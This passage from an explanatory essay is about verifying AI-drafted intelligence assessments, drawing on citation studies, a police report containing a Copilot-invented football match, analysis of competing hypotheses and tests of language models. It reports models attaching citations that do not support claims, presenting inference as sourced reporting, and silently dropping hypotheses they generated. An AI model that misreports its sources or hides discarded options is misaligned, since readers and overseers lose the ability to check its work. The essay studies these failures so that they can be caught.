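| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

To find the problems, an analyst has to read the cited page closely enough to compare it with the claim. Clicking a few links and glancing at the pages would reveal almost nothing wrong with any of these models.

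Onweller and colleagues found that when AI agents searched more, their sources supported a smaller share of their claims. As the limit on tool uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. An agent that has read more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

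These figures probably overstate how often the models were wrong. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page did not mention it, or if the judge was unsure. The software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge can also make mistakes, which the researchers tried to limit by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions. Studies of this size more or less have to use an AI judge. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a similar audit of search engines and research agents, needed about 80,000 decisions on factual support, and paying people to make them would have cost too much.

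Onweller and colleagues tested agents on the open web, but an intelligence analyst usually works from a closed file. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, because they compared what each AI agent wrote with the text it had received. They studied three open-source research systems in which several agents pass material to one another. Some agents summarise web pages, some write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The researchers sampled up to 10 sentences per agent from each of 20 research tasks.

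They sorted the mistakes into four types. The agent's input may not support the sentence at all, which they call a hallucination. The input may support the sentence but have no citation itself. The agent may leave out the citation, or its citations may cover only part of the sentence.

Agents that handled one document at a time had the lowest mistake rates, from 0.9% to 14.9%. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that extracted passages from single documents made mistakes in 3.8% of cases, but the rate was 62.0% when AI-Q summarised all the documents from a search together. In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. So for most of its errors, the orchestrator had some support for its sentence, but a reader who followed the citations would not have found it.

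The study is small, and its AI judge agreed with the human annotators on only 76% of 50 test sentences. But its main finding makes sense, because combining documents gives an agent more chances to attach a fact to the wrong source. The finding suggests that an analyst with limited time should check sentences that draw on several documents before those that summarise one. The researchers also raised citation recall by about 5% by telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and by giving it excerpts from the original sources instead of another agent's notes.

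Dropped qualifiers are easy to miss, even for someone who opens the source. The roadworks log in the invented example contains the words "no roadworks", and a hurried checker could find them, tick the claim and overlook the time. A qualifier is also lost when "may have met a courier" becomes "met a courier", or when one informant's allegation becomes a plain statement of fact. A checker should therefore compare the dates, numbers, conditions and degree of certainty as well as the topic. Research systems that pass along short excerpts can lose qualifiers before the writing begins, which is why Hirsch and colleagues also tested whether each excerpt still meant the same thing outside its document.

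### Inference and background knowledge presented as reporting

The word "evasively" is a different kind of error, because the cited report is real and the events are in it. The tool added an interpretation and put a citation after it, so a reader will probably assume that the surveillance team observed evasion. The quotation marks that McMahon asks for would make the addition easier to spot. A checker can also delete the descriptive words from a sentence, which here leaves only two red lights and a one-way street.

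The claim about trained intelligence officers has no citation, and nothing in the file supports it. A language model could have picked it up in training from memoirs, news articles or spy novels. It could well be true, but the reader cannot tell where it came from, how old it is or whether it applies to this suspect's service. In an intelligence assessment, it also looks like something the agencies have collected.

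Liu and colleagues wanted search engines to cite a source even for "The Pope is Catholic", which seems excessive for an assessment whose readers are experts. But the claim about trained officers is the only reason the draft gives for thinking that the driving is more common among people evading surveillance than among others, and the likelihood ratio depends on that difference. The tool should cite a document for the claim or label it as general knowledge, so that the analyst knows to check it.

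Intelligence analysts seem to want AI tools to give sources they can trace. Ten analysts with government and military experience asked for this when Reddy, Lee and colleagues interviewed them for *SMARTBOOK* (2023). The researchers then built a system that writes situation reports from news articles and links its claims to those articles. An expert analyst who edited the summaries removed less than 2.5% of the text and spent most of the effort adding evidence, which shows that a mostly accurate draft can still need a lot of sourcing. The system used language models that are now several years old, so the percentage is weak evidence about current tools.

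AI agents have had little public testing on full intelligence assessments. Dimyanoglu (2026) built a team of AI analyst agents as a weekend project and answered the title question of *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* with "Apparently Not." Such a team is attractive because structured analytic techniques, which are meant to reduce bias, take groups of trained people a long time. One person's weekend project can turn up failures worth investigating, but it can't show how often they would occur in an agency's tools.

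### Why a bibliography is not enough

Suppose the tool removes the citations from its draft and lists the surveillance report, the vehicle register and the roadworks log at the end. The reader can no longer see that the register supports only the claim about ownership, or that nothing supports the claim about trained officers. The draft still looks properly sourced, because all three documents are real and relevant.

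The check also takes much longer with a bibliography. The reader has to make four comparisons between an informational claim and a document when the citations are in the text, but fifteen when they are not, because each of the five claims could rest on any of the three documents. An assessment with 50 claims and 40 documents would require 2,000 comparisons, more than a reader is likely to make.

The trade publication SC World notes that ICD 203 already asks analysts to identify which sources support which judgments. A reviewer could ask a human author what a sentence was based on, but with a generated assessment there may be nobody to ask, so the document has to include that information. SC World recommends tagging each judgment with its source and the source's grading, giving the basis for each confidence level, and marking what the tool retrieved and what it inferred. It presents no test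 results for this approach, but the arithmetic above supports its argument.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper about research agents, proposes that every key claim link to specific evidence, and that the link record how the evidence bears on the claim, including where sources contradict each other. A log of the pages an agent opened is not enough, because it does not connect those pages to specific sentences.

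A judgment such as "probably trying to lose the surveillance team" should link to the observations and assumptions behind it, and each observation should link to a passage in a document. If the agency later withdraws a surveillance report, the analyst can then find every judgment that depended on it.

### The football match that never took place

A British police force has shown what can happen when nobody makes these checks. In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports events, against allowing supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. In a written report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

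Craig Guildford, chief constable of West Midlands Police, told MPs in December that the error came from "social media scraping". Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that on 6 January he told them "We do not use AI" and said an officer had "basically Googled" the club's earlier matches. Six days later he wrote to correct himself. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee reports in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that he confirmed the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, that its use was unauthorised, and that officers did not tell him about it at first. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, separately confirms the source of the error in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, citing an interviewee who said the match was "an AI hallucination".

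For the invented match, the dates do not support Computing's headline, which blames the decision to ban the fans on the AI error. The group advised the ban on 16 October, eight days before the meeting for which the police wrote the report, though it intended to use the report to reconsider its advice. AI may have played some part earlier, since the committee found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, some of them from an AI search. Cooke's preliminary findings link only the West Ham match to AI.

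He compared eight statements in the police report with the available evidence. Several correspond closely to the failures described above:

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place | Invention |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris | No support for the claim |
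| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal | Contradiction |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver | Overstatement |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources | Uncertain claim presented as fact |

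According to the committee, Guildford later called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption". So the police had presented an assumption as information, which ODNI's third tradecraft standard is meant to prevent. People could have made most of these mistakes without AI, and the procedure for catching them would be the same.

It would have been hard to apply fully in this case. Police records of a video call with Dutch commanders give a figure of about 2,000 officers, but the commanders told Cooke it was 1,200. Nobody recorded the call, and the British officer who took part disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Cooke also found that some material in the report had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, whose staff might have asked where the West Ham match came from.

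Even a perfect check of every claim in a draft will not reveal what its author left out. The police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but the committee found that the evidence the police gave the group concentrated on the danger from Maccabi's fans. Evidence about a threat to the fans would have pointed to a different explanation of why the match was dangerous.

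## Do other explanations fit the evidence as well?

Even if every citation in the surveillance draft is sound, the man may have been lost or arguing on the phone rather than trying to evade his watchers. To choose between these explanations, a reader needs diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is more probable under one explanation than under another, and an AI tool can cite forty accurate observations without including any.

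### What the rules ask of an alternative

ODNI asks analysts who discuss an alternative to cover matters such as its assumptions, likelihood and implications for US interests. They should also name indicators, which are observations that would make the alternative more or less likely. For the lost driver, one indicator would be a record that he searched for an address on his phone that evening.

The directive does not require an explanation of why the alternative is weaker than the main judgment, but McMahon asks for one. If the tool writes that the man was probably not lost because he lives two streets away, a reviewer can check the address and dispute the inference, which isn't possible if the tool only calls getting lost "a less likely explanation".

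### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

For decades, analysts have had a procedure for comparing explanations, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Heuer (1999) describes it in a chapter of the same name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He was worried about analysts who pick the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that supports it, and stop once they find plenty. They rarely notice that most of that evidence would support other answers too.

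The first of ACH's eight steps is to list the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people from different backgrounds, because psychologists have found that individuals are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis just because there is no evidence for it. Such a hypothesis is unproven rather than disproved, and analysts should keep it until they find some reason to reject it. In the surveillance case, the hypotheses might be that the man was evading watchers, lost, or distracted by a phone call.

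In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis, including assumptions and expected events that didn't happen. For example, if the man was lost, he might have slowed down to read street signs. If the team didn't see him do this, the analyst should ask whether they were close enough to notice.

The third step is to put the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and to work along each row, asking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis. Suppose the team also reported that the man, while stopped, wrote down the number plates of passing cars. With C for consistent and I for inconsistent, the matrix looks like this:

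| Evidence | Evading watchers | Lost | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran two red lights | C | C | C |
| Went the wrong way down a one-way street | C | C | C |
| Stopped at the side of the road | C | C | C |
| Wrote down the number plates of passing cars | C | I | I |
| **Inconsistent items** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

"Inconsistent" here means surprising, not impossible. A lost driver could collect number plates, but he would have no obvious reason to.

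Reading across the rows shows that most of the evidence does little to distinguish between the hypotheses. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. In his worked example, he asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate gets the same mark in every column, because he might say so whatever he planned.

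In the fourth step, the analyst reconsiders the wording of the hypotheses and moves evidence with no diagnostic value to a separate list. In the surveillance matrix, this removes the first three rows, which make up the team's entire original report.

The fifth step is to work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistent items is probably the most likely. The number of consistent items matters much less, because anyone can list many facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis. Evasion ranks first here, with no inconsistent items.

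In the sixth step, the analyst asks how the conclusion would change if a critical item were wrong or had another meaning. Suppose the observer was 40 metres away in the dark, saw the man writing, and inferred that he was copying number plates. The man could have been writing down directions, or a message from the phone call. The last row then becomes C, C, C, and no hypothesis has any inconsistent items. The matrix no longer gives the analyst a reason to prefer evasion, although the file still contains three incidents of bad driving that appeared to support it.

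Some invented figures show how much the judgment depends on that one row. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule put the probability of evasion at 25% based on the driving alone. If evading drivers are 20 times as likely to copy number plates as others who drive this way, the fourth item raises that probability to 87%. This moves the judgment from "unlikely" to "very likely" on ODNI's scale, but it returns to "unlikely" if the observer was mistaken.

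The seventh step is to report how likely each hypothesis is relative to the others, and why any were rejected. Heuer considers an argument for a judgment incomplete without this, but admits that analysts had seldom done it. Some thought that discussing alternatives made a report less persuasive, and some feared that a reader might seize on one of them.

The last step is to name future events that would show things are taking a different course. For example, the analyst might write that a second drive with similar manoeuvres on an unfamiliar route would favour getting lost as the explanation, while a call record for 8 pm would favour distraction. Writing this down early makes it harder to explain the events away later.

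Heuer's most useful example of a missing hypothesis is India's nuclear tests of 1998. The US intelligence community had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argues that the analysts should have considered the possibility that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations. If it was, they would have expected to see no preparations, so seeing none did little to show that no test was coming. He recommends that anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" first ask whether such evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true. An AI tool that rejects the lost driver explanation because "there is no evidence that the subject was lost" makes this mistake, unless the team could have seen such evidence.

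### Does ACH improve people's judgments?

Heuer calls ACH a proven process that increases the odds of getting the right answer, but he reports no trial of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2006), Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in a January 2000 paper and found that it offered a significant advantage.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without ACH on a problem with known correct probabilities, then coded the analysts' written accounts of how they reached their conclusions. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. Evidence was mixed on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, which is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already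 believes. ACH may also have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

Whitesmith (2019) also studied confirmation bias, along with the tendency to give evidence more weight because of when it arrives. *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias in an Intelligence Analysis Scenario* compared people who used ACH with a control group. ACH did not significantly reduce the proportion who showed either bias.

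Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested ACH with uncertain evidence, which is what analysts usually have in intelligence work. In *Coherence of Probability Judgments from Uncertain Evidence*, 227 participants assigned probabilities to two hypotheses in each of six cases, using reports that varied in source reliability and information credibility. Those who used ACH did no better than those who used no technique. Both groups adjusted their probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires. The ACH group also gave weight to evidence that did not really distinguish between the hypotheses, the error the matrix is supposed to prevent.

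One explanation for these results is that the marks in the matrix discard too much information. The earlier calculation assumed that the bad driving was three times as common among evading drivers as among others, which makes it diagnostic. But bad driving would be unsurprising under all three hypotheses, so it gets a C in every column and the fourth step removes it. Heuer says only that evidence consistent with every hypothesis "may have" no diagnostic value, but an analyst working quickly through forty rows could easily forget that qualification.

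Counting also treats a weak inconsistency like a strong one. Suppose the file contained three more facts. The man drove his own car and left his phone on, both slightly surprising if he was trying to disappear, so evasion gets two inconsistent marks. He was also two streets from his home, so getting lost gets one. Counting these marks favours getting lost. But if each of the first two facts is half as probable under evasion as under getting lost, and the third is 20 times as probable, the three facts together favour evasion by 5 to 1, assuming they are independent.

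The count also leaves out base rates, which supply the prior probabilities. Without the number plates, all three hypotheses in the surveillance matrix score zero. An analyst should not conclude that they are equally likely, because distracted drivers vastly outnumber people evading surveillance, though less so among suspected spies.

Heuer's chapter contains much of a defender's reply. He calls the count "only a rough ranking" and says that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. He includes background assumptions in the list of evidence, so a base rate can have its own row. He also allows analysts to replace the marks with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis is true. These measures deal with the arithmetic fairly well, but an analyst who takes all of them has more or less gone back to Bayes' rule and still has to estimate the probabilities.

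The better defence of ACH is that it makes people spend time on explanations they would otherwise have ignored, and that the finished matrix lets a colleague see exactly where they disagree with the analyst. There is less experimental evidence on these benefits. Karvetski and Mandel, for instance, supplied both hypotheses, so their participants had no chance to think of a third. For an AI draft, the matrix is probably most useful as a record that reviewers can dispute. A reviewer can question the I in the "lost" column without accepting that the column with the fewest I's must be right.

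### What language models do with the task

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, has argued that AI makes the analysis of competing hypotheses both more important and more achievable. The second claim is easy to believe, since a matrix of seven hypotheses and 40 items of evidence has 280 cells, and a language model can fill them in far faster than a person can, though it may not fill them in well.

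In the first months of GPT-4, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023), in *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, gave the model Heuer's eight steps and asked whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in its war with Ukraine. The model's training data ended in 2021, so they supplied background on the invasion. The model produced three hypotheses: Russia would use nuclear weapons, would fight a purely conventional war, or would use nuclear weapons only as a bargaining tool. It filled in a matrix, rated the third hypothesis most likely, and listed milestones to watch for.

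Coulthart and colleagues compared the result to a first draft by an entry-level analyst. The format was right, but the second and third hypotheses overlapped. A Russia that threatens to use nuclear weapons while fighting with conventional ones fits both, so much of the evidence could not distinguish between them. A neat matrix can hide this kind of overlap. The exercise was a demonstration with one question and no known answer, so it did not measure how often GPT-4 would have been right.

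*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested models on problems with known solutions. The problems were three sets of fictional intelligence reports that instructors use to train analysts, each containing 41 to 111 reports. Some reports concern a hidden plot and the rest are irrelevant. The models had to find the relevant reports and work out what the conspirators were planning.

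One plot involves the Holland Queen, a container ship on its way from Amsterdam to Boston. In the solution, terrorists have loaded containers onto the ship as part of a plan for a radioactive bomb, and an explosives expert is on board. The models' summaries described facts from individual reports, such as the ship's destination and expected arrival, but did not suggest that its cargo might be dangerous. Because the summaries left out this hypothesis, comparing the others could not have identified it.

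The researchers gave the models a memory that grouped related reports into lines of investigation. This improved the sorting but did not lead the models to the hidden plots. For the set containing the Holland Queen, the F1 score, which is 1 when a system selects all the relevant reports and no others, rose from 0.65 with a simple clustering method to 0.81 with the memory. Yousuf and colleagues also described two people with similar names, and the models guessed that there might be a connection. When the researchers added two more people to the description, the models stopped guessing this.

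The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several smaller models of the same period, so their failures don't establish a limit on what AI can do now. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did substantially better. Part of the evaluation used automatic text comparisons that could barely tell one plot from another, but the researchers also read the answers, and the finding about the missing cargo doesn't depend on a score.

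*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) reported a much larger test of 15 language models on HypoArena, a new benchmark of 988 cases. Each case began as a document that experts had finished, such as an accident report, a scientific paper or an engineer's account of a server failure. Software removed the conclusions and kept the facts. In an accident case, for example, the model receives the timeline, instrument readings and maintenance history, but not the official cause. It must then propose hypotheses worth investigating and give evidence for each.

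The cases cover biomedical science, machine learning, social science, financial analysis, IT operations and safety investigation, but not intelligence. Safety investigation is probably the closest, because investigators of aircraft and chemical plant incidents also have to explain events from incomplete records. Intelligence analysts, however, may also have to deal with people who are trying to deceive them.

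An AI judge compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into ratings, with each model starting at 1,500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at about 1,650 each, followed by GPT-5.4 at 1,631. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest, at 1,290. According to the researchers, the best models proposed more hypotheses that differed meaningfully from one another, with sharper mechanisms, while the weaker ones kept to a few familiar directions.

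### Did the structured skills help?

Zhong and colleagues also let the models use 12 structured analytic skills, which they adapted from an intelligence textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson. These included ACH, listing and testing assumptions, devil's advocacy, and a "premortem", in which the model supposes that its leading hypothesis is wrong and works out why. Each model chose which skills to use and in what order.

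Across all the cases, nine of the 15 models got a higher rating with the skills and six got a lower one, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. The researchers found almost no relationship between a model's original rating and the change, so the skills did not consistently help weak models more than strong ones.

The type of case mattered more. Their ratings by subject show the following:

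| Subject | Models that improved with the skills | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | 12 | 3 |
| Financial analysis | 11 | 4 |
| IT operations | 10 | 5 |
| Machine learning | 5 | 10 |
| Social science | 4 | 11 |
| Biomedical science | 2 | 13 |

A model could submit any number of hypotheses in the first three subjects but had to submit just one in the other three. Techniques for generating and comparing several explanations may help more when the answer can contain several, though the subjects differ in other ways too. If that is the reason, the results are moderately encouraging for intelligence assessments, which are supposed to include alternatives.

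The gains are not good evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in particular, because the models could combine it with 11 other skills and the comparison does not separate its effect from theirs. Some of the gains are also only a few points and may mean very little.

The researchers found one way the skills can do harm, which they call candidate compression. In several of the records they inspected, a model generated a rich set of explanations but submitted only a few. A reviewer who sees only the final assessment would conclude that the tool had never generated the others, when it had dropped them without giving a reason. An agency could address this by having the tool keep its full list of hypotheses, with a reason beside each one it rejected.

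HypoArena also has a reference answer for each case, which GPT-5.4 wrote from the full expert document. The reference answers were ranked anonymously alongside the models' answers and came fourth, behind three of the models. This is not evidence that those models are better than expert investigators at finding causes, because in the safety cases GPT-5.4 was instructed to identify the official cause and then deliberately write hypotheses at a different level of detail or from a different angle. Whether a model beat the reference answer therefore doesn't show whether it named the official cause.

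The reference answers help test whether a model can produce hypotheses that look at least as well grounded as ones drawn from the finished report, but not whether those hypotheses are true. This suits the researchers, who wanted to measure the stage before anyone has reached a conclusion. An agency would also want to know how often the model's hypotheses included the correct explanation.

### Alternatives chosen to lose

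HypoArena asks for a set of hypotheses without a favourite among them. An intelligence assessment has a favourite, and this creates an additional risk. A language model that has already written "the subject was probably evading surveillance" writes its alternatives as a continuation of that sentence. It might offer these:

> The subject may instead have been rehearsing a film stunt, but the file contains no filming permit. He may also have had some other reason to drive this way, but there is no evidence of one.

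The draft now has two alternatives, each with a reason for rejecting it, and a reviewer with a checklist might pass it. But the first alternative is absurd, and the second is so vague that no observation could count for or against it. The draft omits the serious alternatives, which are that the man was lost or that he was on the phone. Compared only with weak alternatives, evasion seems better supported than it is. This may not be intentional, because texts that easily dismiss every alternative to the author's preferred view are common enough for a model to imitate.

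A reviewer's simplest check is to hide the tool's conclusion, give someone else the bare observations, and ask what could explain them. If three colleagues independently write "lost" and the draft does not mention that explanation, the tool should explain why. A second language model can do this check with less effort, but it may have learned the same habits from similar text and overlook the same things. Heuer's advice to use people with different backgrounds applies to models too, as far as it can.

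The reviewer can also reverse the roles by giving the tool the same file with getting lost as the main judgment and evasion as the alternative. If its answer dismisses evasion just as smoothly, its original reasons came from the assignment rather than the evidence. An answer based on the evidence should point out that the number plates are hard to reconcile with getting lost.

Another approach is to strengthen the alternative before judging it. One of HypoArena's skills requires the model to build the strongest possible case against its leading hypothesis. Coulthart and colleagues similarly used GPT-4 as a devil's advocate on the Iran section of the US intelligence community's 2023 threat assessment. GPT-4's suggestions included clarifying the timeline for a possible nuclear weapon. The strongest case that the driver was lost would be that his destination was unfamiliar, a road had recently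 closed and he habitually wrote down directions. If that explanation is still much weaker than evasion, the draft's preference for evasion has held up in a fair comparison.

The reasons for rejecting an alternative should be checked separately. McMahon's requirement to locate the weakness makes this easier, because the reviewer can find the row of the matrix where the alternative is supposed to fail and ask whether that observation would be surprising if the alternative were true. For example, "No filming permit" counts against a film stunt if the city keeps complete records, but "No evidence that he was lost" means very little if the team could not see inside the car.

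These checks examine one draft at a time. To find out whether a tool habitually chooses weak alternatives, an agency would need a set of files with known answers, such as the training exercises that Yousuf and colleagues used, or closed investigations that the model has not seen. Testers would take the files where the tool's main judgment was wrong and count how often its alternatives included the correct explanation. Suppose the main judgment was wrong in 30 of 100 files. If the alternatives included the correct explanation in 25 of those 30, readers would have a reasonable chance of catching the error. If they included it in only two, they would do little to help readers catch it.

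## Which assumptions does the judgment rest on?

All the explanations in the surveillance matrix, whether the driver was evading watchers, lost or distracted, depend on the assumption that the driver was the suspect. Comparing them cannot reveal that someone else was driving, because an assumption they all share does not change their ranking. An analyst has to look for such assumptions separately, and the draft may not mention them.

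### Finding what an assessment leaves out

Logic teachers teach students to find unstated assumptions by writing out an argument as premises and a conclusion, then asking what else must be true for the conclusion to follow. Course notes from the University at Buffalo (2010) give the example of an argument that the ship Bountiful arrived in San Francisco Bay on a certain date because it sailed in on that date. The missing premise is that anything that sails into a place arrives there. According to the notes, readers who add a premise are imposing it on the author, so it seems fairest to add the weakest premise that makes the conclusion follow.

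The argument in the surveillance draft looks like this:

1. The car ran two red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road.
2. The car belongs to the suspect.
3. Trained intelligence officers often break traffic rules to expose people following them.
4. Therefore, the suspect was probably trying to lose the surveillance team.

Because the conclusion says "probably", the missing premises only have to make it probable, not certain. It would be cheating to add "anyone who drives like this is trying to lose a surveillance team", which restates the judgment as a general rule and is false anyway. More useful additions are specific enough to check. The reader then supposes that each one is false and sees what happens to the judgment:

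| Added premise | Effect on the judgment if it is false |
|---|---|
| The suspect was driving | It collapses |
| The suspect is a trained intelligence officer | It weakens badly, because the claim about trained officers no longer applies to him |
| He had no other reason to hurry | It weakens badly, because an emergency would explain most of the driving |
| A driver who wants to expose followers also wants to lose them | It weakens, because he may only have been checking for them |
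| The one-way street had a visible sign | It survives with slightly less support |

The first three assumptions are linchpins. The term comes from Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA manager who promoted "linchpin analysis", according to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023). He called the key variables in an argument "drivers" and the assumptions about them "linchpins", and wanted analysts to state the linchpins explicitly.

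Denying one premise at a time can make an important premise look dispensable when another supports the same point. Suppose two things suggest that the suspect was driving: a neighbour reported seeing him leave in the car, and his phone travelled with it. If the neighbour was wrong, the phone still places him in the car, and if he had lent somebody the phone, the neighbour's report still does. But if the neighbour was wrong and the suspect had lent out his phone, nothing suggests that he was driving. The reader should therefore also deny premises together when they support the same point.

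### The key assumptions check

Analysts have a group exercise for the same purpose, the key assumptions check. The U.S. Army sets it out in four steps in its January 2020 manual on intelligence analysis:

1. Review the current line of thinking and the details that lead analysts to accept it.
2. State the evidence that they accept as true, including anything they have only implied.
3. Ask why each assumption must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
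4. Keep only the assumptions that must be true for the line of thinking to stand, and consider what might show that they are false.

For each assumption, the analysts also ask how confident they are in it, why, and whether the assumption is really an uncertainty. If the team never saw the driver's face, "the suspect was driving" is an uncertainty. A traffic camera image might show who was driving.

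The Army recommends doing the check at the start of a project, though it is worth repeating any time before the judgment is final. It also advises doing it with other people, because analysts are often unaware of their assumptions and cannot check themselves effectively. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which draws on a textbook, suggests including outsiders and sorting assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported. An AI tool that lists the assumptions in its own draft probably needs outside help too.

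A set of online notes, also called *Key Assumptions Check*, applies the exercise to the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Investigators first assumed that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. The notes rate "acting alone" as highly likely but not certain. They describe the witness who reported the van as credible, but point out that more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the suburbs. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice.

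The notes were written with knowledge of the answer, which makes the exercise look easier than it would have been in 2002. The check would have led investigators only to allow for a second person, not to reject the lone sniper theory. That would still have helped, because police who treat the white van as a fact may let a blue car pass.

### What a single probability hides

Suppose an analyst, using new invented figures, thinks there is a 70% chance that the suspect was evading surveillance if he was driving. If he was not driving, he cannot have been evading anyone in that car. With E for evasion and D for the suspect driving, the overall probability is:

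P(E) = P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | not D) × P(not D)

If there is an 80% chance that he was driving, this gives 0.70 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.20 = 56%, which is "likely" on ODNI's scale. If the chance is 75%, it gives 52.5%, which is a "roughly even chance". This small change in how sure the analyst is that he was driving changes the word in the judgment, even with no new information about the driving. The analyst needs to be about 79% sure that he was driving to write "likely", and below about 64% the right word is "unlikely".

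An assessment that reports only the 70% presents a conditional probability as the overall one. Readers see a figure well inside the range for "likely" and have no reason to question the assumption about who was driving.

Reporting only the 56% also leaves out how much the judgment depends on the driver's identity. A team that saw the suspect's face but found his driving ambiguous might reach 56% too. Learning who was driving would not change that team's estimate, but in the original case it would move the probability to either 70% or zero. A reader who knows about this dependence can decide whether to wait for the traffic camera image before acting.

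Analysts already have to state linchpins and what follows if they are wrong. Under the second tradecraft standard, on uncertainty, ODNI also asks them to explain how far a judgment depends on assumptions. A draft that did both might read:

> If the suspect was driving, he was likely evading surveillance (70%). He was probably driving (80%), because the car is his, but the team did not see the driver's face. The overall probability that he was evading surveillance is 56%. If somebody else was driving, this judgment about the suspect is wrong.

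McMahon asks an AI tool to identify its linchpin assumptions, but his list omits the requirement to explain what follows if they are wrong, which he mentions only in a note. An agency that tested a tool against the list alone could pass one that named the driver's identity as a linchpin but didn't explain that the judgment would not hold if the identification were wrong.

A judgment loses more probability when it rests on several linchpin assumptions. If it is 70% probable when three independent assumptions all hold and impossible otherwise, and each assumption has an 80% chance of being true, its overall probability is 0.70 × 0.80³, or 36%, which is "unlikely". The loss is usually smaller in real cases, because a judgment can often still be true when an assumption fails, and the assumptions may be related. For example, if somebody else could have been driving on the suspect's orders, the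 analyst might count that as evasion and give the judgment a probability above zero even if the suspect wasn't driving.

### When assumptions conflict

Assumptions can also contradict one another, particularly in a long document. For example, page 3 of an assessment might treat a suspect's phone call about a meeting as sincere, assuming he believes his phone is secure, while page 19 treats his leaving the phone at home as a precaution, assuming he believes somebody is listening to it. Each interpretation makes sense on its own. Assumptions can also conflict across several reports in one investigation, and an AI tool that drafts each section from different passages may never compare the assumptions behind them.

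To check for this, an analyst can list every assumption with its page, the judgment that depends on it, and the person and period it concerns. Thirty assumptions make 435 pairs, which are too many to compare easily. If the assumptions divide evenly among six subjects, such as the phone or the car, only 60 pairs share a subject. The period matters because people's beliefs change. If the suspect learned about the phone tap between the call and the day he left the phone at home, the assumptions are consistent, but the assessment should say that he learned about it and how the analyst knows.

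Some contradictions involve more than two assumptions. An assessment might assume that only the suspect and his wife drive the car, that his wife was abroad, and that he was at his office until ten. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three, because the team watched somebody drive the car at eight.

Assumptions that are consistent with each other can also mislead readers when several judgments share one. Suppose the tool judges that the suspect was evading surveillance and, from the car's later movements, that he visited a contact. Each judgment is 70% probable if he was driving and impossible otherwise, so with an 80% chance that he was driving, each has an overall probability of 56%. A reader who treated the judgments as independent would calculate the chance that both are wrong as 0.44 × 0.44, or 19%. The actual chance is 27%, even if the judgments are independent once the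 driver is known, because a mistake about the driver would make both wrong.

### The assumption behind the Iraq estimate

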